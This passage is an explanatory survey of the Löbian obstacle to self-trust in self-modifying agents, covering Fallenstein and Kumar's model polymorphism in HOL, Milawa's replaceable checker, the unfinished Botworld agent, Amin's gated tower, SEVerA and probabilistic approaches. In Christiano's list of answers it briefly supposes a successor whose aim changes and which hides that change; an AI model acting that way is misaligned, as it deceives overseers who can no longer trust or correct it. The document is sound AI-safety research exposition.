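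Fallenstein shows by induction that the system is sound whatever number K stands for. If K is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose that everything the system proves is true when K is n. If the system proves C, then C is true when K is n, so C′ is true when K is n + 1. The new axioms are therefore true when K is n + 1.

Herreshoff asked why Löb's theorem doesn't make the system inconsistent. The sentence "0 = 1" doesn't mention K, so if C is "0 = 1", C′ is the same sentence as C. The axiom then becomes "if K > 0 and the system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". To apply Löb's theorem, one would first have to remove the condition K > 0, but the system cannot prove it. One could add K = 12 as an axiom, but this would give a new system that proves the old one consistent, which is harmless.

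The game did not show that this trick was necessary. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, had a program that recognised programs like itself and so also kept doubling. Dai asked Fallenstein for a problem that only the K method could solve, but Fallenstein did not have one yet. Yudkowsky objected that such programs lack naturalistic trust, since they treat "modify myself" differently from other actions. The K method uses ordinary reasoning about what the accepted program will do, but it too depends on counting rounds. Fallenstein was also unsure whether it would carry over to agents that maximise expected utility.

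### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein's first post also contained a hint of the version later used in HOL. Set theory has larger and smaller models, and the same proof can be about different things in each. For instance, ZFC proves "if ZFC has a model that is a set, then ZFC is consistent". Interpreted in one model, this statement may apply to a smaller model, and interpreted in a model larger than the first, it applies to both of them.

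In HOL, Fallenstein and Kumar replaced the constant K with a variable t that counts large cardinals. They defined an assumption about µ, LCA t, as follows:

- LCA 0 means that the type of individuals fits inside µ.
- LCA (t + 1) means that µ is strongly inaccessible and has a strictly smaller subset for which LCA t holds.

LCA 1 therefore requires one strongly inaccessible cardinal, LCA 2 requires one with another below it, and so on. For a predicate Safe without type variables, their program proves:

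For every v, if inner HOL proves ⌜for every t, LCA t → Safe t v⌝, then for every t, LCA (t + 1) → Safe t v.

To see why this holds, we assume LCA (t + 1) for a particular t. Then µ is strongly inaccessible, so it is large enough for a reflective model of inner HOL. It also has a smaller subset for which LCA t holds, and this subset corresponds to a set in the model because it is smaller than µ. In this model, we can interpret inner HOL's own type variable µ as that set, which makes the quoted assumption LCA t true. If inner HOL has proved that LCA t implies Safe t v, the quotation of Safe t v is also true in the model, so Safe t v holds outside it.

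The model may vary with t, which is roughly where the name model polymorphism comes from. Each use of Nuprl's rule has a particular level. Here, a single proof in inner HOL covers all values of t, and it can be interpreted in outer HOL at whatever level is needed.

The conclusion is slightly weaker than the sentence that inner HOL proved, because LCA (t + 1) assumes more than LCA t. The theorem therefore doesn't have the form □X → X, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. The remaining step is to show that the weaker conclusion is enough for a system every time.

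### An operating system that replaces itself

Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. The simplest safe policy is to require a proof that the new version won't overwrite the file before its own first update, and to check that the update-handling code is unchanged. Verifying a system with this policy requires a correct proof checker and a reflection principle, but each has to be established only once.

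A more flexible system would also accept updates that change how later updates work, for example by replacing the proof checker. It then has to require a proof that the new version is safe together with everything it might install. Let Safe t v mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Before installing v, the system demands a proof in inner HOL of this sentence:

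⌜for every t, LCA t → Safe t v⌝.

We want to show that the first version, v₀, is safe for any number of updates.

With no updates (t = 0), Safe 0 v₀ means only that v₀ doesn't overwrite the file before being replaced. Engineers can verify this in the usual way, without any principle about trusting proofs.

**One update (t = 1).** Safe 1 v₀ also requires that every version v that v₀ might install satisfies Safe 0 v. We don't know which v this will be, but v₀ installs it only with a proof of the required sentence. By the theorem about inner HOL at t = 0, the existence of this proof implies "LCA 1 → Safe 0 v". So if LCA 1 holds, v₀ is safe for one update.

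For two updates (t = 2), every v that v₀ might install has to satisfy Safe 1 v, which covers v's own behaviour and that of whatever v installs. The same theorem with t = 1 gives "LCA 2 → Safe 1 v", so if LCA 2 holds, v₀ is safe for two updates.

| Updates | What each new version v must satisfy | What the proof about v gives | Result for v₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Not needed | Safe 0 v₀ |
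| 1 | Safe 0 v | LCA 1 → Safe 0 v | LCA 1 → Safe 1 v₀ |
| 2 | Safe 1 v | LCA 2 → Safe 1 v | LCA 2 → Safe 2 v₀ |

Trusting the proof costs one level, because inner HOL assumed LCA t and we have to assume LCA (t + 1). But installing the update leaves one update fewer to worry about, so we need only Safe t v to establish Safe (t + 1) v₀. The two shifts cancel, and the numbers in the last column always match:

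for every t, LCA t → Safe t v₀.

This is the sentence that v₀ requires of its updates. A new version with the same design can meet this requirement because the argument can also be carried out in inner HOL. The theorem about inner HOL is an ordinary theorem of HOL, with the large cardinals as an assumption inside it rather than an extra axiom. Inner HOL has the same rules as HOL, so it can prove the theorem too. The proof about v₁ can therefore use the theorem to justify trusting v₁'s updates, the proof about v₂ can do the same for v₂'s, and no version has to work in a weaker logic than the one before.

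Like Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories, the method works better when the goal is to avoid a disaster than when the goal is to get a button pressed. A system that always leaves the button for its next version to press has not failed after any particular number of updates, so it could count as safe for every t even if the button is never pressed.

### What the designers still have to assume

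The designers can conclude that v₀ is safe for a thousand updates only if they assume LCA 1000, and that it is safe for any number of updates only if they assume LCA t for every t.

Adding this assumption to inner HOL as an axiom would not remove the problem, because outer HOL would then need a still stronger assumption to trust inner HOL's proofs, as Gödel's theorem requires. The versions of the operating system therefore prove only conditional statements about each other, and only the people who switch on v₀ assert the condition. Unlike the agents in descending trust, all the versions have the same logical strength, and only their designers assume more.

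Fallenstein and Kumar point out that LCA t holds for every t if µ has the size of a Mahlo cardinal. Such a cardinal, κ, is strongly inaccessible and has κ strongly inaccessible cardinals below it. The usual definition is stronger and implies this. There are therefore chains of every finite length below κ, as LCA t requires. A Mahlo cardinal is far more than necessary, since any strongly inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it would suffice.

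If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that Mahlo cardinals exist, so an engineer who verified the operating system this way would be relying on an assumption well beyond ordinary mathematics. But Fallenstein and Kumar note that the assumption is not uncommon in set theory, and type theorists have used it to justify a kind of definition in dependent type theory. It is also a single assumption, fixed in advance, that doesn't grow as the system is updated. The designers may well have more reason to worry about mistakes in their definition of Safe than about this assumption.

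### Two complaints from a reviewer

In 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that was considering whether to fund MIRI, had twelve anonymous reviewers assess some of MIRI's recent papers. Soares published replies to their comments. An external reviewer of the HOL paper noticed two gaps.

One concern was the lack of a case study. Fallenstein and Kumar describe a self-replacing operating system but do not build or verify it, and the reviewer warned that the approach could fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict. The reviewer was willing to see the omission as either a flaw or an obvious next project, and placed the work in the "high-risk-high-reward quadrant".

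The other gap, which the reviewer thought non-experts might miss, was the lack of an executable proof checker inside HOL. Without a program that decides whether to accept a purported proof, Safe 0 v₀ has nothing to refer to.

Soares agreed with the reviewer's overview and replied that Kumar was leading the follow-on project the reviewer had in mind.

Part of the necessary proof checker already existed. Kumar and colleagues had written the kernel of HOL Light as a set of functions in HOL, proved that any theorem these functions return follows from the rules of inner HOL, and produced a matching implementation in CakeML. But this kernel creates theorems one rule at a time and doesn't read finished proofs. The operating system would still need a program that takes a proof as data, carries out each step with the kernel's functions, and checks that the last step gives the required sentence about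 v.

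## Has a self-modifying system been verified this way?

Nobody seems to have built the self-replacing operating system that Fallenstein and Kumar described. The closest working system, Milawa, is older than their paper. It is a theorem prover that Jared Davis wrote for a 2009 doctoral thesis at the University of Texas, and it replaces its own proof checker while it runs. A machine-checked proof from 2014 shows that Milawa never prints a false theorem. Kumar and Fallenstein attempted something harder, a robot in a simulated world that could replace all of its own code, but did not finish it. Two designs from 2026 use proofs to control changes to an interpreter and to agents built on language models.

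### Milawa's replaceable checker

LCF-style provers build every proof out of primitive inferences as they run, which is safe but makes long proofs slow. Davis wanted a small trusted kernel that avoided this slowness. Myreen and Davis explain in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* that Milawa starts with a simple checker called proofp, which accepts only primitive steps, and that a user can later replace it with one that accepts bigger steps.

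Milawa can run a new proof checker and also prove theorems about it because its logic is also a programming language. The logic describes recursive functions on numbers, symbols and pairs, and every function that a user defines in it, including a proof checker, also exists as a Lisp program.

A replacement takes three steps:

1. The user defines a new checker, say new-proofp, as a function in the logic.
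2. The user supplies a proof of the new checker's *fidelity claim*: whenever new-proofp accepts a proof of φ, there is also a proof of φ that the original proofp would accept.
3. The checker currently in use checks this proof. If it accepts the proof, the kernel uses new-proofp from then on.

Suppose the new checker can reorder a long chain of "or"s in one step, while proofp needs dozens. One can prove the fidelity claim by writing a function that expands the big step into small ones and showing that the result is always a valid proof. Milawa never has to run this function, because knowing that the longer proof exists is enough.

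In a longer paper with the same title, Davis and Myreen (2015) describe ten such extensions, which they call Levels 2 to 11. The first adds rules for propositional logic. Level 10 adds conditional rewriting, which replaces a term with an equal one when some condition holds, and Level 11 adds whole proof-finding procedures. The supporting proofs contain about 13,000 theorems and take up 8 gigabytes.

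According to Davis's website, Kookamara, we can trust the second checker because the first, which we already trust, has verified it, and so on up to the last. Davis used the last and most powerful prover to find the proofs, and had it write them out in a form that the first checker can read. Although this way of finding the proofs was circular, trusting the checkers is not, because each later checker goes into use only after an earlier one has approved it.

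### Down to the machine code

This reasoning still depends on the first checker. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that if a prover has a bug, someone may be able to use the bug to prove that the prover has no bugs. Anyone who uses prover A to verify prover B therefore has to trust A, even if A and B are the same program. Myreen and Davis used a different prover, HOL4, and proved three things:

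- Milawa's logic is sound.
- The kernel, about 2,000 lines of Lisp, follows this logic.
- Jitawa, a Lisp system that they had written in order to run Milawa, executes the kernel correctly on an x86 processor.

Earlier work had usually left out the last part. *Metamath Zero* (2019) gives the example of Harrison's 2006 verification of HOL Light, which did not cover OCaml, the language HOL Light runs in. OCaml let programs alter strings after creating them, so a user could prove false theorems despite the verification.

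Combining the three results gives a theorem about the machine code. For any input on which Milawa halts, it either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems. This covers every replacement of the checker, including checkers that nobody has written yet. The argument is by induction on the replacements. Suppose the current checker accepts only sentences that the logic proves. If it accepts a fidelity claim, then the logic proves that claim. The logic is sound, so the claim is true, and the new checker also accepts only sentences that the logic proves.

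A parent agent cannot use the same argument to approve a successor, because it cannot prove that its own system is sound. Myreen and Davis could prove that Milawa's logic is sound because they worked in HOL, which is considerably stronger.

They found no bugs that would let Milawa prove something false, and only two minor mistakes. A table that records how many arguments each function takes was missing an entry, and users could define functions with malformed parameter lists. They also noticed that their theorem depends on keeping Lisp's print function out of Milawa's logic. Milawa announces its theorems by printing them, so a user's function that could print might announce a theorem that Milawa had never proved.

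Some of the software is unverified, including a 200-line C program that allocates memory before the verified code starts. The user interface is also unverified. It lets people skip proofs and add any axioms they like, which does no harm because the verified part checks the finished proof afterwards. The interface therefore has the same role as the suggester in a suggester–verifier agent.

### Why Löb's theorem does not stop Milawa

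Let □₁φ mean that proofp accepts some proof of φ, and □₂φ that the new checker does. The fidelity claim is then

for every φ: □₂φ → □₁φ.

Before Milawa switches to a new proof checker, it requires a proof that every formula φ the new checker accepts also has a proof that the original checker, proofp, accepts. Löb's theorem does not apply to this claim, because it limits statements of the form □φ → φ, which go from the existence of a proof to the truth of φ, while Milawa's claim is only about which proofs exist. If the new checker is an exact copy of proofp, the claim is trivial, so Milawa can accept copies of its checker forever without needing a weaker logic each time.

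In Milawa, the step from "the checker accepted a proof of φ" to "φ is a theorem" happens in the kernel's main loop, not in a proof in the logic. The loop is ordinary code that calls the current checker and records the result. Users can replace the checker, but Milawa has no command for replacing the loop.

A suggester–verifier agent could use the same arrangement, with a permanent loop that acts only on approved proofs. It could switch to any checker that accepts nothing the first one would reject. Designers who believe that the first checker's theorems are true could then trust every action the agent will ever take, without needing a reflection principle inside the agent's logic.

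The arrangement has two drawbacks. First, the new checker can be much faster but can never prove anything new, so the agent could not adopt a further axiom even if it had good reason to. Second, the special rule covers only the agent's own checker. Building a second machine with the same checker and the same loop would be an ordinary action, which the agent would have to prove safe, and it would then face the Löbian obstacle again. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked for naturalistic trust to avoid this kind of split between internal changes and outside effects.

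### A robot that can rewrite all of itself

MIRI designed a world where this split would be hard to maintain. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein released Botworld, a grid of squares that changes step by step according to fixed rules. It contains programmable robots that can inspect, build, destroy and reprogram other robots. *Exploring Botworld* describes an update that divides each step into an environment phase, which settles what happens on the squares, and a computation phase, in which the robots run their programs.

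In most mathematical models of agents, the agent and its environment only exchange inputs and outputs. Such an agent cannot understand that heat might cause errors in its memory, as MIRI noted in its announcement. In Botworld, a robot's computations are part of the world, so other things in it can interfere with them. Botworld also allows games in which a robot's code matters as much as its behaviour. For example, a robot might carry something valuable to its neighbour's square only if the neighbour's code is the shortest program that does nothing. To get the prize, the neighbour has to rewrite itself into that program, not merely do nothing.

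A robot in Botworld also can't treat its main loop as permanent, as Milawa does, because another robot might overwrite it. An argument that the robot will stay safe has to account for that and for everything else that may happen in the world.

Kumar and Fallenstein used their Future of Life Institute grant to try to build, in Botworld, a suggester–verifier agent that can turn itself into a provably safe agent with the same overall design. Besides protecting a particular robot from destruction, the agent might raise the minimum utility it demands of its successors. They described their eventual purpose more modestly as finding out how far existing provers were from being able to do this, and bringing them closer.

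Kumar and Fallenstein first had to define Botworld in HOL. Their definition has a function that takes the state of the whole world and returns the next state, and the robots run programs written in CakeML. An agent that compares two actions also needs to know what would happen if it took either of them, so they used a state with a hole where the agent's choice goes. The choice consists of a command for the current step and a policy, the program that the robot will run from then on. The suggester has to prove that its command and policy together are at least as good as the defaults.

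If the suggester's theorem comes from an LCF-style prover, where only the kernel can create theorems, the verifier only has to check that the theorem has the correct form. To justify trust in later versions, Kumar and Fallenstein planned to use model polymorphism, counting Botworld's time steps instead of an operating system's updates.

### How far the project got

By January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had defined Botworld in HOL and designed the suggester–verifier program. They had only partly proved the program correct, and the library for model polymorphism was unfinished. So even the first agent, before any self-modification, did not yet have a complete guarantee. They mentioned public code and a draft report, but do not seem to have published a final report or a finished agent.

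One difficulty was running the suggester. The agent receives the suggester as quoted code, and the natural way to run it is with an "eval" operation, which executes such code. CakeML had no verified "eval" at the time, so Kumar and Fallenstein instead pasted the suggester's text into the agent's program before running it. That works for a suggester the designers know in advance, but it is awkward for an agent that is supposed to write and run new suggesters.

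The other difficulty was the size of the proofs. The suggester has to prove something about the future of Botworld, so the logic it uses needs its own definitions of Botworld, the utility function, and all the machinery of model polymorphism. Since Botworld's robots run CakeML programs, the definition of Botworld has to include what those programs do. These definitions all have to exist in the inner copy of HOL, and the reflection library from 2015 became disproportionately slow as the number of definitions grew.

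Kumar and Fallenstein started on a second library that would, where possible, add definitions as axioms instead of constructing them. They also automated some of the quotation needed to move between the levels. The 2015 library did not support added axioms, so the axioms in the second library presumably need some other justification.

Kumar still thought that a self-improving Botworld agent looked possible, but with more work than expected. He estimated that it would take four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the prerequisites. The $36,750 grant could have paid for only a small part of this. The result still suggests that the main barrier at that point was engineering, at least for a toy world and a simple notion of safety. But an estimate is weaker evidence than a working agent, and the unfinished parts included the model polymorphism library, which was needed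 for trust in successors.

### The missing tools arrive

Two of the missing tools now exist, and Kumar helped to build both. The first is Candle, the verified prover that the Botworld agent was supposed to use. Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar presented it in *Candle* in 2022, along with a proof of its soundness. Candle is a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, and the proof covers the machine code, as Milawa's does. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the guarantee applies to theorems that Candle prints on a special output channel that the kernel controls, which solves the printing problem that Myreen and Davis ran into.

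Candle has essentially the same logic as HOL4, so its soundness proof, unlike Milawa's, needs an assumption about a universe of sets. *HOL with Definitions*, an earlier paper on the kernel by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, made the same assumption.

CakeML's list of that earlier work also includes a verified proof checker for higher-order logic, which Oskar Abrahamsson published in 2020. Unlike the 2014 kernel, it can read a finished proof as data. The Open Philanthropy reviewer had noticed that Fallenstein and Kumar's paper lacked such a program, among other gaps.

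The second tool is Eval, an operation that Sewell, Myreen and colleagues (2023) added to CakeML in *Cakes That Bake Cakes*. Eval compiles and runs new code while a program is running. The old and new code can call each other and share values, and the type system stops the new code from forging theorems. A Botworld agent could use Eval to run a suggester it had just received.

Including the compiler in a running program was easy, since it could already compile itself, but proving that this was correct was much harder. CakeML programs pass through eight intermediate languages on the way to machine code, and Sewell and colleagues had to define what newly loaded machine code means in each of them. Their solution gives the formal definition of the language, but not the running program, every piece of code that Eval will receive, in advance. The definition can then compare the loaded machine code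 with what the compiler should have produced.

CakeML never frees the memory used by code that Eval adds, so an agent that kept rewriting itself this way would eventually run out of memory and halt. Eval also works only on Linux-based systems with x64 processors, where the instructions that make new code executable are unverified.

Nobody seems to have used these tools to finish the Botworld agent. Someone would still have to complete the correctness proof and make reflection fast enough. Adding Eval to the robots' language would probably make the definitions even larger. But Kumar made his estimate before AI models could write long formal proofs. Claude has since written all of Coquand's Agda proof, so the rest of the Botworld project might now need much less than four years of human work.

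### Amin's gated tower

In the 1980s, researchers built programming languages in which a program can change the interpreter that runs it. That interpreter runs on a second interpreter, which runs on a third, and so on, in what they called a reflective tower. These languages were very flexible but hard to reason about, because one line of a program could change the meaning of all the others. Mitchell Wand showed that in one such setting, two programs are interchangeable only if they are identical apart from their variable names, so even 1 + 1 and 2 are not interchangeable.

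Amin proposes to keep the tower but require a proof for every change. The design has three parts:

- The *substrate* is the system that changes.
- The *proposer* suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. It can be a person, a search procedure or a language model, and nobody has to trust it.
- The *gate* is a small trusted program that checks the evidence.

In Amin's main example, the substrate is a tower of interpreters for a language like Lisp. The user's program is at level 0. Level 1 stores the interpreter's rule for applying functions as data, under the name base-apply, and a program at level 0 can request to replace it. The gate between the two levels checks the request against a policy stored at level 1. The policy requires the new rule to be a *conservative extension* of the old one, which means that every expression that had a value before must keep that value. The proposer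 has to supply a proof of this that Lean's kernel accepts.

In this language the function comes first, so (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2, which is 3. Under the original rule, (2 3 4) has no value because 2 is not a function. Suppose a program proposes a new rule that multiplies the items together when the first is a number. The value of (2 3 4) is then 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The new rule doesn't affect expressions that start with a function, so (+ 1 2) is still 3. The change is therefore a conservative extension, and the gate admits it once this is proved.

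Now suppose the program proposes to run the old rule and double any number it returns. This would change the value of (+ 1 2) from 3 to 6. The change is not a conservative extension, so no valid proof exists, and Lean's kernel rejects the proposal before it can affect the running program.

Functions make the required proofs harder than these examples suggest. An expression can evaluate to a function, which may carry variables and their values, so comparing the text of two functions isn't enough. Amin borrows a technique from the CakeML project that relates functions by comparing the variables they carry.

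If each change preserves all existing values, then any number of changes will preserve the values of the original language, without using up levels of trust. But the policy guarantees only that old values stay the same. A program that relied on (2 3 4) causing an error, for example, could behave differently after a change. A different kind of safety would require a different policy.

Löb's theorem doesn't block the proof, because the proof is about a particular rule whose code is available and doesn't have to cover proofs that someone will find later. Lean's kernel is also outside the tower, so no program in the tower can change it.

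The policy itself can change if the gate one level up allows it, and this could bring the obstacle back. Replacing the proof requirement with a quick test of the new rule's code may cause no trouble, since one might be able to prove in Lean that every rule that passes the test is a conservative extension. But suppose the new policy accepts any rule that another program has proved conservative in Lean's own logic. To justify this policy in general, one would need "if Lean proves that the rule is conservative, then it is" for every rule, including the one that doubles numbers. If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove all of these statements.

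One could probably get around this as Milawa does, by requiring only that a new gate accept nothing that the old one would reject. Amin doesn't settle which policy changes are possible. The paper's open questions include the proof theory of repeated reflection and which substrates and gates can never work together.

### Contracts that survive retraining

Agents built on language models often improve by changing their models' parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what a model outputs. Nobody can tell from these numbers what a retrained model will do. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves properties of the program around the model, using proofs that do not depend on the parameters.

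A language model, the planner, writes an agent program that calls other models. For each call, the planner also writes a contract, a logical formula that the output has to satisfy. For example, a contract for an agent that handles refunds might require that no refund exceed the price the customer paid. When the program runs, a wrapper checks each output against its contract and rejects those that fail. If necessary, the wrapper falls back on an alternative that a verifier has already shown to satisfy the contract.

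The method has three stages:

1. **Search.** The planner writes candidate programs with their contracts.
2. **Verification.** A verifier proves that a program meets its hard requirements whatever values the parameters have.
3. **Learning.** Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make the agent perform better.

Training can't invalidate the proof, because the proof already covers every possible setting of the parameters. It shows that the program will block any output that violates the contract, without requiring a prediction of what later versions of the model will do. The method thus follows the Vingean principle, though it came from a quite different line of research.

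Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on writing verified programs in the language Dafny, on symbolic mathematics, and on τ²-bench, where agents must use tools while following a policy. They found no violations on any task, and SEVerA performed better than both unconstrained agents and the best earlier methods. A correct proof already implies no violations, so that result mainly confirms that the implementation works. The improvement in performance is more informative, because one might have expected the constraints to make the agents worse.

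SEVerA has the same structure as a suggester–verifier agent, with an untrusted source of proposals, a check and a safe default. But SEVerA's wrapper checks the model's output directly, whereas the verifier in the earlier design checks a proof that an action is good. If the refund is $30 and the price was $50, the program can compare the two numbers. It never has to infer that a claim is true because somebody has proved it, so it doesn't need a reflection principle. Training also leaves the contracts, the wrapper and the verifier unchanged.

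This works only for requirements that a program can check by looking at an output, such as "the refund is at most $50." A program can't check "this new agent will never destroy the robot" that way. A contract could require the model to supply a proof of that claim, but the program would then have to trust proofs it has not yet seen, just as a Botworld agent does.

| System | What may change | What someone must prove | What follows | Löb's theorem |
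|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa | The proof checker | The new checker accepts nothing that the first would reject | Every theorem it prints is true | Avoided, because the main loop is permanent and the claim is only about proofs |
| Botworld agent (unfinished) | All of the agent's code | The new code and command are at least as good as the default | Nothing yet; the goal was safety through successive versions | Faced, with model polymorphism as the answer |
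| Amin's tower | The interpreter, and the policies of its gates | The new rule preserves all existing values | The original language keeps its meaning | Avoided for changes of rule, because Lean's kernel is outside; open for changes of policy |
| SEVerA | The models' parameters | The program meets its requirements for all parameter values | No output violates its contract | Avoided, because the program checks outputs directly |

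## Does the problem matter for agents that do not reason by proof?

Hardly anyone expects advanced AI to act only on formal proofs, and MIRI did not either. The case for its work therefore depends on whether other kinds of agents have similar trouble trusting themselves and their successors. In 2016, before deciding on a grant to MIRI, the Open Philanthropy Project consulted four technical advisers about this: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.

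According to Open Philanthropy, the advisers generally did not think that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing risks from AI, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, in which training adjusts the parameters of a large network and nobody writes down its rules of inference. The leading AI systems of 2026 use deep learning, so this condition seems to be coming true. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, but it called its view of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative". It had fewer doubts about the quality of the HOL paper, which an outside reviewer found technically impressive.

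### Heuristics, probabilities and extra axioms

One adviser who reviewed the HOL paper expected agents to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic when it helps but don't fundamentally work by proving theorems. Soares replied that heuristics that approximate an unworkable method probably won't work well either. He added that diagonalization, the kind of self-reference behind Gödel's theorem, isn't specific to logic. Suppose a device reads a program's yes-or-no forecast of what the device will do and then does the opposite. The forecast will be wrong whether the program uses proofs, statistics or a neural network.

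The reply is strongest if the heuristics approximate formal proof. People who rely on their memory don't seem to be approximating a proof that their memory is reliable. If the heuristics work the same way, the failure of the proof-based ideal may only show that it was the wrong ideal. But this objection doesn't undermine Soares's underlying point that anyone who designs heuristics for self-reference would like to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable and which fail.

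Another adviser thought that the obstacle would probably disappear for probabilistic reasoners who judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. This adviser also doubted that anyone would understand practical AI systems well enough to prove much about them. Soares agreed with most of this, including the prediction that principled probabilistic reasoning wouldn't have analogous problems. But he thought that aligning AI that is smarter than people without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be harder than the adviser believed, and that using basic research to influence which kind of AI comes first would be easier.

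The adviser who expected heuristic reasoners also suggested a finite supply of reflection axioms, which Soares thought would treat only a symptom. The same adviser proposed that an agent could improve one component at a time while each component kept some fairly weak property. Soares wrote that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help.

### Trust as a forecast

The adviser who favoured probabilistic reasoners cited an essay by Christiano, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. It describes a hypothetical agent, A, that shares our values and estimates any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as we do. A is considering whether to build another agent, B. A can estimate how well things will go if B exists, just as it estimates other quantities. If B has the same goals, A should realise that B's existence will tend to be good, and it can weigh this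 against the risks without proving anything.

Christiano concluded that a human-level reasoner would treat self-improvement as an ordinary decision under uncertainty. Researchers would therefore probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could safely leave it to such an AI.

One might worry that a long series of redesigns requires near certainty at each step. Christiano had several answers:

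- An AI with human-level judgement can assess the reliability of a design as well as human engineers can.
- The most worrying bug is an unusual one. It would have to leave the new program working almost as intended, change what the program aims at, and lead the program to hide the change.
- Earlier versions can watch their successors operate and check that the changes work.
- The number of important changes is small. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by more than 13, which would make most of the earlier design work obsolete.

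If Christiano is right about the last point, a hundred levels of descending trust would be plenty for redesigns. But in Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent also uses up a level whenever it justifies an ordinary action by relying on its own later decisions. An agent that forecasts its successor's reliability doesn't need levels for either redesigns or ordinary actions.

Another worry is that designers might leave out some valid pattern of reasoning, and the AI would then design successors that reject it too. Christiano doubted this, because an agent that wants accurate predictions will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning produce them. People similarly learned to trust themselves from experience, without an axiom.

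On this view, an agent should treat its own judgement as strong evidence, like the opinion of a wise colleague, but let further information override it. Let X be the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 50%". If an agent learns that it gives X a probability of 49%, it can change its mind and accept X. Its previous opinion was evidence about X, but learning exactly what that opinion was gives it better evidence.

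The essay's main assumption is that A estimates well even when B is more capable. Past good judgement is weaker evidence about new kinds of situations, where a successor's mistakes would be hardest to foresee. Christiano also left open how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, and how the output of a reasoning process can count as evidence. He thought these were good questions but that they called for quite different techniques from MIRI's.

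### Confidence that no proof supports

In a 2021 post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Rogers argued that the obstacle comes from a mistaken idea of trust. A parent agent that reasons in a logic L can't prove that L leads only to true conclusions. This limit applies to its own proofs as much as to its successor's, yet the parent acts on its own proofs. Rogers concluded that the parent must already have a confidence in L that is not a theorem of L.

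This confidence concerns the connection between the symbols of L and the world, which the rules of L can't guarantee. For example, a chess program that doesn't know about castling may reason correctly from the rules it has and still draw false conclusions about the game. Since the agent's confidence is in L, the parent can rely on a proof in L from its successor for the same reason that it relies on its own. Rogers added that the agent should be less than certain of this belief and revise it when experience shows that it was wrong.

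In the comments, one reader objected that the same problem recurs in a stronger system. Let L′ be L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent that reasons in L′ can trust agents that use L, but not agents that share its extra belief, so it can't trust a copy of itself. Rogers replied that the successor's beliefs don't matter if it acts only on valid proofs in L. The successor could even hold contradictory beliefs, as long as they never affected those proofs.

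Rogers had said that the agent's reasoning wouldn't change, so the reader then asked what the agent would do differently. If the parent may use L′ but the successor only L, the successor has a weaker logic, as in descending trust. If both may use only L, the parent still can't justify building the successor. Rogers answered that any definition of trust under which an agent can't trust itself is a bad one. The reader later conceded that insisting on a definition that forces the obstacle had been a mistake, but still didn't understand the alternative.

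Rogers explains well why people act on proofs and why an agent may accept a proof it already has. But building a successor is an action, and a suggester–verifier agent takes an action other than its default only if its verifier accepts a proof. For an unproved belief to help, the agent would need a new rule for when such a belief justifies an action. Weaver's assertibility logic supplies such a rule, but the procrastination paradox returns when the chain of agents is endless. Rogers's post does not supply one, although it proposes a belief that is less than certain and open to revision, which suggests using probabilities.

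### Self-trust in logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes a reasoner that trusts its future beliefs without proving that they will be right. On day n, it gives each sentence φ a probability Pₙ(φ), interpreted as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes the theorems of a formal system such as PA. Efficient programs called traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm that computes such prices.

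Its guarantees follow from this one condition, because if the prices had a lasting flaw that was easy to describe, some trader could exploit it forever.

For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols is guaranteed to approach 1 as n increases. Its probability that PA is consistent approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1. It therefore comes to expect that any particular search for a contradiction will fail, but never becomes certain that no contradiction exists. It can learn to trust a stronger system such as ZFC in the same way, if that system is consistent.

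The self-trust theorem is about the inductor's own later probabilities. It needs some notation:

- φ₁, φ₂, … is a list of sentences that a program can write out efficiently.
- f(n) is a day later than n.
- pₙ is a threshold, which may depend on the prices up to day n.
- Wₙ measures whether the later probability, the one that φₙ has on day f(n), is above the threshold. Wₙ is 0 if the later probability is at most pₙ. It rises steadily to 1 as the later probability increases from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, where δₙ is a positive number that one can choose as small as one likes, and it stays at 1 above that.

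Let Eₙ be the expected value according to the inductor on day n, and let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Wₙ) ≥ pₙ · Eₙ(Wₙ) − εₙ,

where the error εₙ approaches 0 as n increases. If we ignore the error and divide by Eₙ(Wₙ), we get roughly this: given that φ will later have a probability above p, its probability now is at least p. For example, if the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of φ, then under that supposition it is already at least 95% sure, even if φ otherwise looks unlikely. If the supposition itself is very improbable, however, Eₙ(Wₙ) may be smaller than the error, and the inequality then guarantees nothing.

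A proof-based agent needs the principle "if I will prove X, then X" to trust its own future proofs, but Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this in general. A logical inductor satisfies an approximate version of the principle, which does not have to be a theorem of the formal system whose theorems the inductor takes as input.

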